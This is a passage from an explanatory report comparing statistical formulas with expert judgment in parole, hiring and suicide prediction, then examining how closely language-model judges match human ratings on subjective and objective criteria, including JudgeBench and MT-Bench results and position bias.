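By the equation, the tutor would need a C of about 0.28 to match the formula built from their own weights. The tutor might depart from that formula deliberately, because a reference tells you more about some students than others, but Kuncel and colleagues report that C is usually zero or very small in actual studies.

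A formula built from an expert's own judgments is called a model of the judge. In a 1970 paper, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that such a model can predict outcomes better than the expert it imitates, even though building it requires no data on outcomes. Fitting one set of weights to many judgments averages out their random variation, which is also how a machine can improve on the noisy labels it learns from.

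The advantage is smaller than commonly believed, at least over experienced people. Kaufmann and Wittmann compared judges with models of themselves on 52 tasks. The models' correlation with the outcome was 0.07 higher on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices, most of them students, but only 0.03 over experts, with a confidence interval that included zero. On four weather-forecasting tasks, which combined students and experts, there was no difference. Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23, but only some of the studies reported enough detail to make the corrections. Consistency alone may therefore not explain a gap as wide as the one for job performance, and the hiring formulas probably had better weights too.

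Formulas also make better use of base rates, or how often an outcome occurs among similar cases. Suppose 30% of parolees with a certain record reoffend, and nothing else in their files helps predict which ones will. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the parolee reoffends, 0 if he doesn't), so lower is better. A formula that gives every parolee a 30% chance of reoffending scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21.

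A parole officer who goes by first impressions might instead give half the men 10% and the other half 50%. If those impressions are unrelated to what the men later do, the officer scores 0.25, the same as for saying 50% for every man. The officer's distinctions feel like knowledge of the individual, but they only move the forecasts away from the true rate.

Recht generalizes this argument. If two cases look identical in the data, a rule has to give them the same forecast, and the forecast with the best average Brier score is the rate at which the outcome occurs among cases like them. He concludes that once everyone agrees to score predictions on average, statistical rules win "almost by definition", and calls the contest a rigged game. That goes a bit too far as an account of the studies. Real formulas have to estimate the rates from limited past data, and an expert may know something that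 isn't in the data, so the experts could have won, and occasionally they did.

### Equal weights

The exact weights in a formula often matter little. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes considered formulas with unoptimised weights, including ones that weight every clue equally. These too predicted numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition did, and Dawes describes equal weighting as "quite robust".

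A calculation with two unrelated clues, measured on the same scale, shows why. If the best formula weights the first clue twice as heavily as the second, a score that weights them equally still correlates with the best formula at 3/√10, or about 0.95. If the best formula correlates with the outcome at 0.50, the equal-weight score correlates with it at about 0.47. The loss is smaller when the clues are related, as grades and test scores usually are. If the clues correlate at 0.5, the equal-weight score correlates with the best formula at about 0.98. Someone still has to choose relevant clues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

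One of Dawes's examples is a rule that predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The rule classifies 40 of the 42 couples correctly, whereas calling every couple happy would classify 30 correctly. Later small studies found similar results.

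This rule predicted marital happiness well from two counts, even though happiness in a marriage is a very personal matter and the couples judged it themselves. A machine might similarly predict which smells people dislike. No marriage counsellor competed against the rule, so the result doesn't show that a formula beats an expert.

### Broken legs and overrides

Many clinicians objected that statistics about groups cannot apply to a person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life will determine what he does. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine. He wrote that if every patient were unique in that sense, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be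 useless too.

Meehl raised a better objection. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put his chance of going close to zero, while a formula that doesn't include broken legs will still give 90%. Meehl accepted that experts may notice such exceptions, but he answered that we can count how often they are right when they claim to have found one. If they do worse than the formula in those cases, he argued, we should ignore the claim.

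Some prison and probation services have made that count possible. Many in Canada use a questionnaire called the Level of Service inventory, which turns facts about an offender into a risk score. One version adds up 43 items and places the offender in one of five categories, from very low to very high. Officers may then raise or lower the category for reasons the score leaves out, which is called a clinical override.

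*Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) reviews what happens when officers override the score. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender received a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a study of 38,689 offenders in Ontario, the score had an AUC of 0.740 and the override had an AUC of 0.456, slightly worse than a coin toss. Several other studies had similar results. One earlier study found that overrides improved the predictions, but it included only 19 overrides.

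Officers also override scores too often for most overrides to be broken legs, which are rare facts that almost settle the question. Studies of adults typically find that officers override between 6.5% and 16.5% of scores. In one sample of sex offenders, they overrode 49.8%, and nearly all of those changes raised the person's category. Overriding half of a group's scores is closer to applying a second, unwritten rule to that group than to responding to rare facts.

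One weakness of this evidence is that officers may not be trying to predict. An officer might put a sex offender in a higher category because another offence would be especially serious, even if it is unlikely. Frechette and Lussier, who studied 15,744 offenders in Quebec, suggest that officers use overrides when they see a mismatch between someone's predicted risk and how the service ought to manage that person. Closer supervision may also prevent some of the crimes that would have proved the officer right. Both points make the AUC a poor test of the officer's decision. They are also reasons to record the level of supervision separately from the predicted risk, so that readers of the file don't mistake caution for a forecast.

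Formulas can also go out of date. Recht considers this the most worrying practical problem, because populations change and medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades even though they lose accuracy within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less concerned about hiring. They argue that what makes a good manager has changed little since the mid-twentieth century, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless a clue starts to predict the opposite outcome. Both can be right if some fields change faster than others. Either way, someone has to keep checking the formula against new outcomes.

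### Structured professional judgment

Some professions have settled on a compromise called structured professional judgment. The professional follows a guide on which risk factors to examine and how to assess each one, but then makes the final judgment instead of adding up a score.

Evidence from child protection favours the compromise, though not firmly. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) pooled 28 studies of tools that estimate whether a child will come to harm, and found that structured judgment predicted best. Actuarial tools had an AUC of 0.662. Checklists that experts had agreed on, which leave more to the assessor's own values and expertise, had an AUC of 0.580.

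A 2017 meta-analysis on the same subject, whose methods Zhu and colleagues largely followed, ranked the actuarial tools first. A 2009 review of risk assessments for sex offenders ranked structured judgment between actuarial scores and unstructured opinion. The findings conflict, possibly because these syntheses compare tools that different researchers tested on different groups. Meehl's design avoids that problem by comparing experts and formulas on the same cases.

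None of these results support relying on unaided judgment. It remains unclear whether a person or a formula should make the final judgment when both use the same list of factors.

### Low accuracy on a checkable outcome

A formula can predict better than an expert and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suicide prediction is the clearest example. Suicide counts as an objective outcome here because researchers can usually look it up in a mortality register. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 ways of sorting people into higher and lower risk. The data covered about 20 million people, of whom 106,902 died by suicide.

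The odds of suicide were 7.7 times higher in the high-risk groups than in the lower-risk groups, but in studies that followed a whole group of people over time, only 2.8% of those labelled high-risk died by suicide.

Both figures can be true because suicide is rare. On average, the methods classified as high-risk 44% of the people who later died by suicide and 16% of those who did not. In a group of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom will die by suicide, a method with these rates would flag 44 of those 100 and 1,584 of the other 9,900. It would miss 56 of the 100 deaths, and fewer than 3% of the people it flagged would die by suicide.

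Machine learning did not clearly solve the problem. Its odds ratio was 11.6, against 4.7 for clinical judgment, but the estimates were so uncertain that Corke and colleagues could not rule out chance. The comparison also favoured machine learning, because it used models fitted to known deaths and left out the later tests on new patients. A hospital that gave intensive treatment only to the high-risk group would miss more than half of the deaths, whether a psychiatrist or a computer had chosen the group. Although the outcome is objective, it is hard to predict because it is rare and the clues are weak.

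### What people still supplied

Professionals have defended judgments about parole, psychiatric prognosis, hiring and admissions as matters of experience and intuition. The public seems to agree, at least about reoffending, since people rated predicting it as less objective than playing the piano. Formulas usually equalled or beat the experts at these tasks. If "subjective" means that experts reach their answers by intuition, the rule of thumb that automated judgment goes wrong on subjective tasks has been misleading for much of the past century.

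The stricter definition holds up better, because researchers can tell whether an expert or a formula did better only when there is an agreed way to check the answers. Nearly all of this research therefore covers questions that are objective under that definition, even if the experts answered them by feel. It cannot show that a formula would be better than a teacher at grading an essay. A model built from the teacher's past grades would be more consistent than the teacher, but nobody could tell whether its grades were better, because there is no outcome to compare them with.

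Some outcomes were themselves opinions, which allows a rough test of whether formulas lose their advantage as the outcome becomes more subjective. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models of the judge gained 0.08 where the outcome was objective and 0.03 where it was another person's judgment. This difference fits the rule of thumb, but only four of the 52 tasks had another person's judgment as the outcome, and the uncertainty around their average gain runs from −0.19 to 0.25.

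The hiring data show the opposite pattern. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas beat experts by the widest margin when predicting job performance, which in these studies generally meant supervisors' ratings. A formula may predict those ratings well partly by capturing what supervisors happen to like, so it may not be better than the expert at finding good workers.

People also supplied much of what went into the formulas. The hiring formulas combined test scores with marks that human assessors gave for interviews and group exercises. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) describes a typical study of heart disease, in which researchers first ask doctors what they look for in an electrocardiogram and then fit a statistical model to those features. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

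So in many of these studies the machine only added up the scores. A person had already decided that a candidate seemed confident or a patient seemed withdrawn, and had turned that impression into a number. In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could still barely recognise written characters, but he did not rule out that better ones might one day do some of this work. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed patient records, so machines can use much more of what a clinician writes down. A language model that reads an interview transcript and scores the candidate does work that the older studies left to people.

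## Where do language models used as judges match human ratings?

A language model can score an interview transcript, an essay or another model's answer from an instruction in ordinary language, without any record of outcomes or past scores. People can therefore use it on almost any task, including those with no checkable answer. This allows a more direct test of the rule of thumb than the older research did, because the same model can judge the same material on both subjective and objective criteria.

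### How an LLM judge works

The instruction, or prompt, contains the material to judge, a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) and the required format of the verdict. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to score answers in Indian languages. One contains a question, an answer, an instruction not to browse, and criteria such as whether the language is clear. For each criterion the judge picks "yes", "somewhat" or "no", which count as 2, 1 and 0.

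The main alternative to scoring answers is pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or "not sure" if they are essentially equal. The two methods expose different faults. For example, a judge that is too generous to every answer will give the wrong scores but may still pick the better answer.

Details of the prompt, such as the rating scale, can change a model's scores. Li and colleagues had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common scale. The intraclass correlation between a model's scores on the different scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for open-ended answers. For the smallest model, Mistral 7B, it was 0.48 on the open-ended answers. The models were at least less consistent on the task that most people would call more subjective.

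### Checking a judge against people

Researchers can easily make mistakes when they validate a judge, which involves having several people independently rate a sample of the same material and measuring how closely the judge's scores follow theirs.

Percent agreement can be as misleading here as it was for the two caseworkers. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback in a test is correct, a judge with exactly those rates will be right 89% of the time but accept three-quarters of the incorrect feedback.

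A subtler mistake is to compare a judge's correlation with the average of several raters to the correlation between two individual raters, because an average is easier to match. On one criterion in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, two raters correlated with each other at 0.474, while a judge correlated at 0.519 with the average of three raters and at 0.418 with a single rater. The judge seems to outperform people if the 0.519 is used, but the like-for-like figure is 0.418. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the increase from 0.418 to 0.519 almost exactly, so it comes from averaging the ratings, not from the judge's skill.

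In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and an LLM judge scored work from three tasks. The judge's correlation with the people's average was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for building acronyms. The paper treats agreement between two raters as the practical ceiling for the judge, but this comparison is mismatched because the judge was measured against an average, and the real ceiling is higher. The paper regards the scoring as highly subjective on all three tasks, yet the judge's correlation was more than three times as high for image generation as for either of the others.

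### The same judges on different criteria

The best evidence for the rule of thumb comes from 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Mukherjee and colleagues compared three people's ratings of every answer with those of five models (GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B). The people and models used the same three criteria: task quality (whether the answer meets the task's constraints), linguistic acceptability (whether it would sound grammatical and natural to a native speaker) and hallucination (whether it contains unsupported content). The researchers class task quality as objective and the other two as subjective.

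Here the answers, people and models stay the same, and only the criterion changes. Comparisons between psychiatrists and fingerprint examiners can't isolate the effect of the task, because the people and the cases differ too. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair.

| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge-person as a share of person-person | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
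| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Hallucination | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.349 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.356 |

The human raters agreed less with each other on the two "subjective" criteria, which lowers the highest correlation any judge could reach with them. Dividing each judge-human correlation by that maximum gives 0.61 for task quality, 0.40 for hallucination and 0.35 for linguistic acceptability, so noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of the gap.

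The 88% figure somewhat overstates agreement, because correlation doesn't measure whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient overall. Mukherjee and colleagues also report a version of kappa that penalises this and counts large disagreements more heavily. By this measure, the judges reached 73% of the human level for task quality, 56% for hallucination and 52% for linguistic acceptability. The criteria rank in the same order as they do by correlation, but the judges fell well short of people even on the checkable criterion.

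Agreement between human raters also differed by language. Two people's ratings of task quality correlated at 0.61 in Marathi but only 0.20 in Odia, which is lower than the 0.53 for hallucination in Malayalam. The Odia figure is based on 60 answers, so it may be partly due to chance.

Newer models may do better, since all five judges are well behind the current best. The same study offers a little evidence from GPT-5.5, which also judged a separate set of health answers. Its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human ratings, but the records did not identify individual raters, so nobody can tell how much of the low correlation is due to disagreement among the raters.

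A smaller test is consistent with the main result. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on each of 100 samples. The judges matched the majority 78–84% of the time on whether the work addressed the requirements, and 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. Without knowing how often the experts agreed with one another on each criterion, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the judges.

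### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

On linguistic acceptability, two language-model judges agreed with each other about as much as two people did (0.356 versus 0.357), but a judge and a person agreed much less. Someone who looked only at agreement between judges would conclude that they were as reliable as people, and might stop paying for human ratings.

Model judges can agree with one another because their ratings all reflect what people value, or because they share a tendency that people don't have. A shared tendency is quite likely because the models have similar training data and methods. In examples from the health answers, the models gave weight to medical completeness, while people cared more about whether the patient could afford the treatment and whether the answer was reassuring. When the models chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one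 another and 0.128 with people. Using models from different companies may not help much, since the two judges with the most similar scores were OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how much averaging several judges helps by holding out one of the three human raters at a time and comparing both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two. They report angles, whose cosines are the correlations in the table. The last row is an estimate from the Spearman-Brown formula.

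| Correlation with the average of two people | Task quality | Hallucination | Linguistic acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Five judges, averaged | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| One other person | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Five other people, averaged | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Five model judges together beat one person on task quality and come close on hallucination and linguistic acceptability. The researchers extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of one person on those two criteria, scoring 0.43 against 0.44 for hallucination and 0.40 against 0.43 for linguistic acceptability. The comparison with five people shows that adding people improves the ratings much more than adding models does, because people's errors have less in common.

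Some researchers rely on agreement between model judges because they distrust human ratings. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well chatbots give emotional support. They argue that human ratings cannot serve as the standard for this test because raters' scores correlate at only about 0.45. They consider agreement among five families of models one of several acceptable substitutes. The five families' combined scores had a correlation of about 0.84.

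If the human disagreement is random, averaging ten people's ratings would raise a reliability of 0.45 to about 0.89, which is good enough for a standard. Huang and colleagues argue that the disagreement instead follows raters' identities and cultures. If so, agreement among models would not show whose standard they share. Huang and colleagues also made artificial chatbots with known faults, and the test ranked them as expected in 13 of 16 predictions. This check is more convincing than agreement among models because it can fail even if all the judges agree.

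### A warning sign from the human ratings

Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for a way to tell, before running any model, which criteria would give judges trouble. They used only the three people's scores and calculated the participation ratio, which measures how many independent patterns the scores contain:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of three independent directions in the scores. If the three people give identical scores, all the variation lies along one direction and d is 1. If their scores are unrelated and equally spread out, d is 3.

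The researchers calculated d for each criterion in each of the three subject areas. It was about 2.1 for task quality, on which the judges did well, and about 2.4 for the other two criteria, on which they did badly. The human ratings alone were therefore enough to distinguish task quality from the other two.

This finding is less new than it seems, because d is nearly equivalent to ordinary agreement between raters. If the three raters' scores are equally spread out and each pair correlates at r, d reduces to 3 / (1 + 2r²). A correlation of 0.45 gives 2.14 and one of 0.35 gives 2.41, almost exactly the values in the study. As one would expect, simple agreement predicted the judges' performance about as well as d did.

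This is a weak test of both measures because there were only nine combinations of criterion and subject area. Among the six "subjective" combinations, d had no predictive value, so it may only distinguish task quality from everything else.

### Is hallucination subjective?

Someone with the right sources could usually check whether an answer contains unsupported content, so hallucination is closer to an objective criterion than a subjective one. If we count it as objective, the judges reached 88% and 66% of the human level on the two objective criteria, with hallucination at 66%, and 58% on the one remaining subjective criterion, linguistic acceptability. This order still fits the rule of thumb, but the two objective criteria are 22 points apart, while hallucination and linguistic acceptability are only 8 points apart.

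One plausible explanation is that the judges couldn't check the claims, because the prompt told them to use only general knowledge and the text provided. A claim about a local health scheme, for example, may be easy to verify with a search but impossible from memory. If so, access to evidence would predict where judges go wrong better than the nature of the criterion would, but the study didn't vary access and can't confirm this. Access may not be enough either, since *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when leading models checked detailed rubric items.

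### Six tasks and two ways to sort them

Labels are a bigger problem in the study by Li and colleagues, in which 12 graduate students and six models scored 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The table shows how closely the models' average score matched the students' average on the 0–5 scale. The average gap is the typical difference between the two averages, as a share of the scale. The last column is an estimate of a single student's reliability, calculated by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to the published reliability for all twelve.

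| Task | Label in the study | ICC, people and models | Average gap | ICC, one student (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | Objective-like | 0.905 | 0.102 | 0.79 |
| Moral choices | Mixed | 0.891 | 0.095 | 0.61 |
| Toxicity | Objective-like | 0.862 | 0.130 | 0.63 |
| Summaries | Subjective | 0.582 | 0.100 | 0.53 |
| Truthfulness | Mixed | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0.38 |
| Open-ended answers | Subjective | 0.517 | 0.085 | 0.43 |

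Task subjectivity predicts agreement between models and humans very well when tasks are grouped by the study's own labels. The ICC averages 0.88 for objective-like tasks, 0.73 for mixed ones and 0.55 for subjective ones.

But a rater can't look up how toxic a sentence is. Under the toxicity prompt, raters consider the "intent to harm, insult, or demean", and people from different backgrounds could reasonably differ on that. Judging moral choices is clearly subjective, yet it has the second-highest ICC, while truthfulness, the task most plainly about facts, has the second-lowest. If we class only truthfulness as objective, its ICC of 0.57 is below the average of 0.75 for the other five tasks, and the same data count against the rule of thumb.

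The low figure for truthfulness doesn't show that the models were wrong. The students and models scored each answer without a reference to check it against, and the questions come from a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. If a student believed one of these falsehoods, a model that disagreed may have been right. Checking who was right requires an answer key, as in tests of whether judges can recognise correct solutions to hard problems.

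Measured agreement depends on the statistic as well as the labels. The average gap between the models' and students' ratings was smallest on open-ended answers, at 0.43 points out of 5, compared with 0.65 on toxicity. The ICC shows better agreement on toxicity than on open-ended answers because it compares the errors with how much the items differ. If most of the open-ended answers are about equally good, small errors can change their ranking. Toxicity scores can range from harmless to hateful, so larger errors affect the ranking less. The ICC is more useful for choosing the best of several good answers, while the average gap may matter more to someone who only needs an average quality score.

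Each task has only 25 items, so small differences in the table mean little. The order of the bottom three tasks changes on the 0–10 scale, where open-ended answers rank above summaries and truthfulness. The gap between the top three tasks and the bottom three is more consistent. The ICCs for similarity, moral choices and toxicity are at least 0.83 on every scale, while those for the other tasks are always below 0.59.

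Agreement between individual students fits that divide better than the labels do. The three tasks on which a single student's ratings were most reliable are also the three on which the models matched the students best. As with the Indian-language answers, disagreement between people seems to be the useful warning sign, however the task is labelled. Six tasks are too few to establish this.

The models' agreement with one another was again a poor predictor of their agreement with human raters. The panel's ICC was 0.82 on truthfulness and 0.57 on summaries, but the models matched the students' ratings about equally well on both.

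### When several ratings are reasonable

All these comparisons assume that a person's rating records what that person thinks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* how this assumption can fail. A rater may think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonably describe a post, which the paper calls rating indeterminacy. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick, and people and models may pick differently even when they interpret the post the same way.

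In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, people call all 30 borderline posts "not toxic". Judge A sorts the posts into the same three groups as people do but, when forced to choose, labels the borderline ones "toxic", so it agrees with people on 70 posts. Judge B labels the borderline posts "not toxic" but misses half of the clearly toxic ones, so it agrees with people on 90. A researcher using standard validation would choose Judge B, even though Judge A catches all 20 clearly toxic posts.

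The remedy is to ask each rater for every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set. Judge A would then match people on all 100 posts, and Judge B's ten mistakes would count against it.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the method. Each model rated every item ten times when it had to choose one answer and ten times when it could give several. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and tested it on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have some property.

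The models handled borderline cases very differently. For the fluency of summaries, the chance that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first as a judge of fluency on one standard measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

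In the experiment's worst case, judges chosen by the standard method performed 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. This figure depends on a simulation, because the existing datasets recorded only one answer per person for each item. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and they tried a range of values taken from the models. When people rarely see two answers as reasonable, some standard measures do nearly as well as response sets.

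This casts some doubt on the gap between objective and subjective criteria. Borderline cases are probably more common on subjective criteria, so part of the judge's apparent failure there may come from the rating form. This problem is most likely in the hallucination ratings, where raters could only answer yes or no, while the other two criteria had a middle option. It is less likely in the six-task study, which allowed fractional scores, and the analysis by Guerdan and colleagues covers only tasks with a fixed list of answers.

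Fixing the problem can take little extra work. A form can include a "maybe" option with a clear instruction on when to use it. For data that people have already rated with single answers, the researchers found that collecting both single answers and response sets on just 100 items let them choose judges almost as well as if they had known all the response sets.

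## Do language models judge right answers better than quality?

The strongest language models are now better at picking the correct answer than at picking the one people prefer, but several popular models are not. The models of 2024 were better at picking the preferred answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if automated judges do worse on more subjective tasks. Correctness is less subjective than quality because an answer key can settle a disagreement about a maths problem, but not one about whether an answer is fluent.

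### Pairs with one right answer

The standard test, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), has 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong. Of the pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. The questions come from exams, puzzles and programming contests that already had answer keys or automatic checks.

The researchers made the pairs by putting each question to GPT-4o several times. They kept only the questions it answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once, then paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both, a judge can't rely on differences in style, and the mistakes tend to be subtle. The method rests on the idea that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

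GPT-4o struggled, judging 50.9% of pairs correctly with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit if its choice changed. The paper compares these scores with 50% for guessing, which is a little harsh because a judge that guessed at random each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs.

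Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 40.3% and judged 47.1%. The four models ranked in the same order on both tasks, but their solving and judging scores matched less closely within subjects. All four judged better than they solved in mathematics and did the reverse in coding, where GPT-4o solved 74% and judged 60% correctly. One plausible reason is that a judge has to spot a bug by reading a program it cannot run.

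Building the test from GPT-4o's answers probably made it hardest for GPT-4o. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while the other four models lost between 1 and 7 points.

### From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on both JudgeBench and MT-Bench, whose labels record which chatbot answer human experts preferred. The table shows six of the judges. The agreement columns give the share of pairs where the judge picked the labeled answer, excluding pairs the experts called a tie.

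| Judge | Kappa, preferences | Kappa, correctness | Agreement, preferences | Agreement, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.451 | 0.309 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.465 | 0.283 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.451 | 0.487 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.457 | 0.606 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.511 | 0.841 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.489 | 0.875 | 84.8% | 95.6% |

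Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.376 to 0.511 on preferences and from 0.271 to 0.875 on correctness. The contrast is clearest among OpenAI's three main models, where kappa on correctness nearly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 while kappa on preferences changed by 0.006.

GPT-4o's low score isn't only a result of judging its own answers, since Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse. A preference test is a poor way to choose a judge for factual work, as Llama ranks fifth of the 21 on preferences but 20th on correctness.

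Most of the difference between GPT-4o's 66.7% here and the 56.6% in the original paper may come from the scoring. Norman and colleagues scored a single verdict per pair. A verdict that flips with the order of the answers is right in one order and wrong in the other, so GPT-4o would get both scores if it flipped on about a fifth of the pairs. Comparing the 2024 figure with a recent one from a different paper will overstate the progress.

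### How ties change the comparison

The kappas appear to include the experts' ties, while JudgeBench has no ties because one answer is always wrong. This difference makes the preference scores look worse than they would in an equal comparison.

Suppose experts call 25 of 100 pairs a tie and, in the other 75, prefer the first and second answers equally often. A judge that never calls a tie and agrees with the experts on 85% of those 75 agrees on about 64 pairs overall. Chance agreement is 0.375, so kappa is about 0.42. Without the tied pairs, it would be 0.70. Ties therefore greatly lower kappa on MT-Bench for a judge that must choose a winner or rarely declares a tie, but they cannot do so on JudgeBench, which has no tied pairs.

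When two verdicts are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. Applying this to the untied pairs gives GPT-4o kappas of 0.66 on preferences and 0.33 on correctness, and Claude Opus 4.6 kappas of 0.70 and 0.91. Opus still does better on correctness than on preferences, the reverse of GPT-4o, but fewer judges show Opus's pattern when ties are excluded. Only seven of the 21 judges do better on correctness by agreement without ties, compared with 15 by the published kappas.

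The difference in spread survives too. Agreement without ties runs from 79% to 85% on preferences and from 65% to 96% on correctness.

### Why preference scores stay level

Disagreement among the human experts is a likely reason for the plateau, because it limits how closely any judge can match their labels. Correctness labels impose a limit only where the answer key is wrong. But Norman and colleagues did not measure how often MT-Bench's experts agreed with one another, so their results can't show how close the judges are to the limit set by expert disagreement.

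The judges could also share a fault that newer models still have. Swapping the order of the answers helps rule out indecision as that fault. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 4% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed, but disagreed with the experts on 15% of the untied pairs. Most of its disagreements therefore remain when the order changes, so making its verdicts more consistent would do little to reduce them.

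The order of the answers matters more when a judge can't tell which one is right. When the order was swapped, the seventeen judges tested this way on both benchmarks reversed their verdicts on an average of 10% of preference pairs and 17% of correctness pairs. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 8% of its preference verdicts and 25% of its correctness verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini reversed 13% and 38%. The two best judges of correctness reversed less often on correctness pairs than on preference pairs, with rates of 2% and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% and 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An organisation can run this check on its own material without an answer key, and a high rate of reversals is a good reason to distrust the verdicts.

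A test for position bias should count reversals as well as how often the judge favours each position. MiniMax M2.7 picked each position almost equally often on MT-Bench, which makes it seem unbiased, but it reversed 18% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Its reversals towards the first position cancelled out those towards the second. Some of these reversals may be ordinary randomness, since it also gave less repeatable verdicts than most judges when shown the same pair again.

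Another pair of benchmarks shows the same plateau with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared three leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five small open ones. On RewardBench 2, which includes mathematics and factual questions, the leading models averaged 92% and the small ones 66%, a gap of 26 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference labels, the averages were 71% and 65%, a gap of 6 points.

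The three leading models also tended to miss the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their errors on the preference labels. A majority vote of the three matched 68% of the labels, slightly below the average of their individual match rates. Noisy labels would produce this pattern, because good judges would all disagree with an eccentric label. So would a taste that the models share and people don't. Researchers need several people's verdicts on each pair to tell these explanations apart.

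### Later models and the value of reasoning

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the hidden reasoning that many recent models do before they answer, so their results may understate what the models can do. Tan and colleagues had already found that reasoning helps. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% on JudgeBench at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges, including 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score on JudgeBench from 84.4% to 93.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning reached 94.7%. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, gained more from reasoning, rising from 65.6% to 84.0%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

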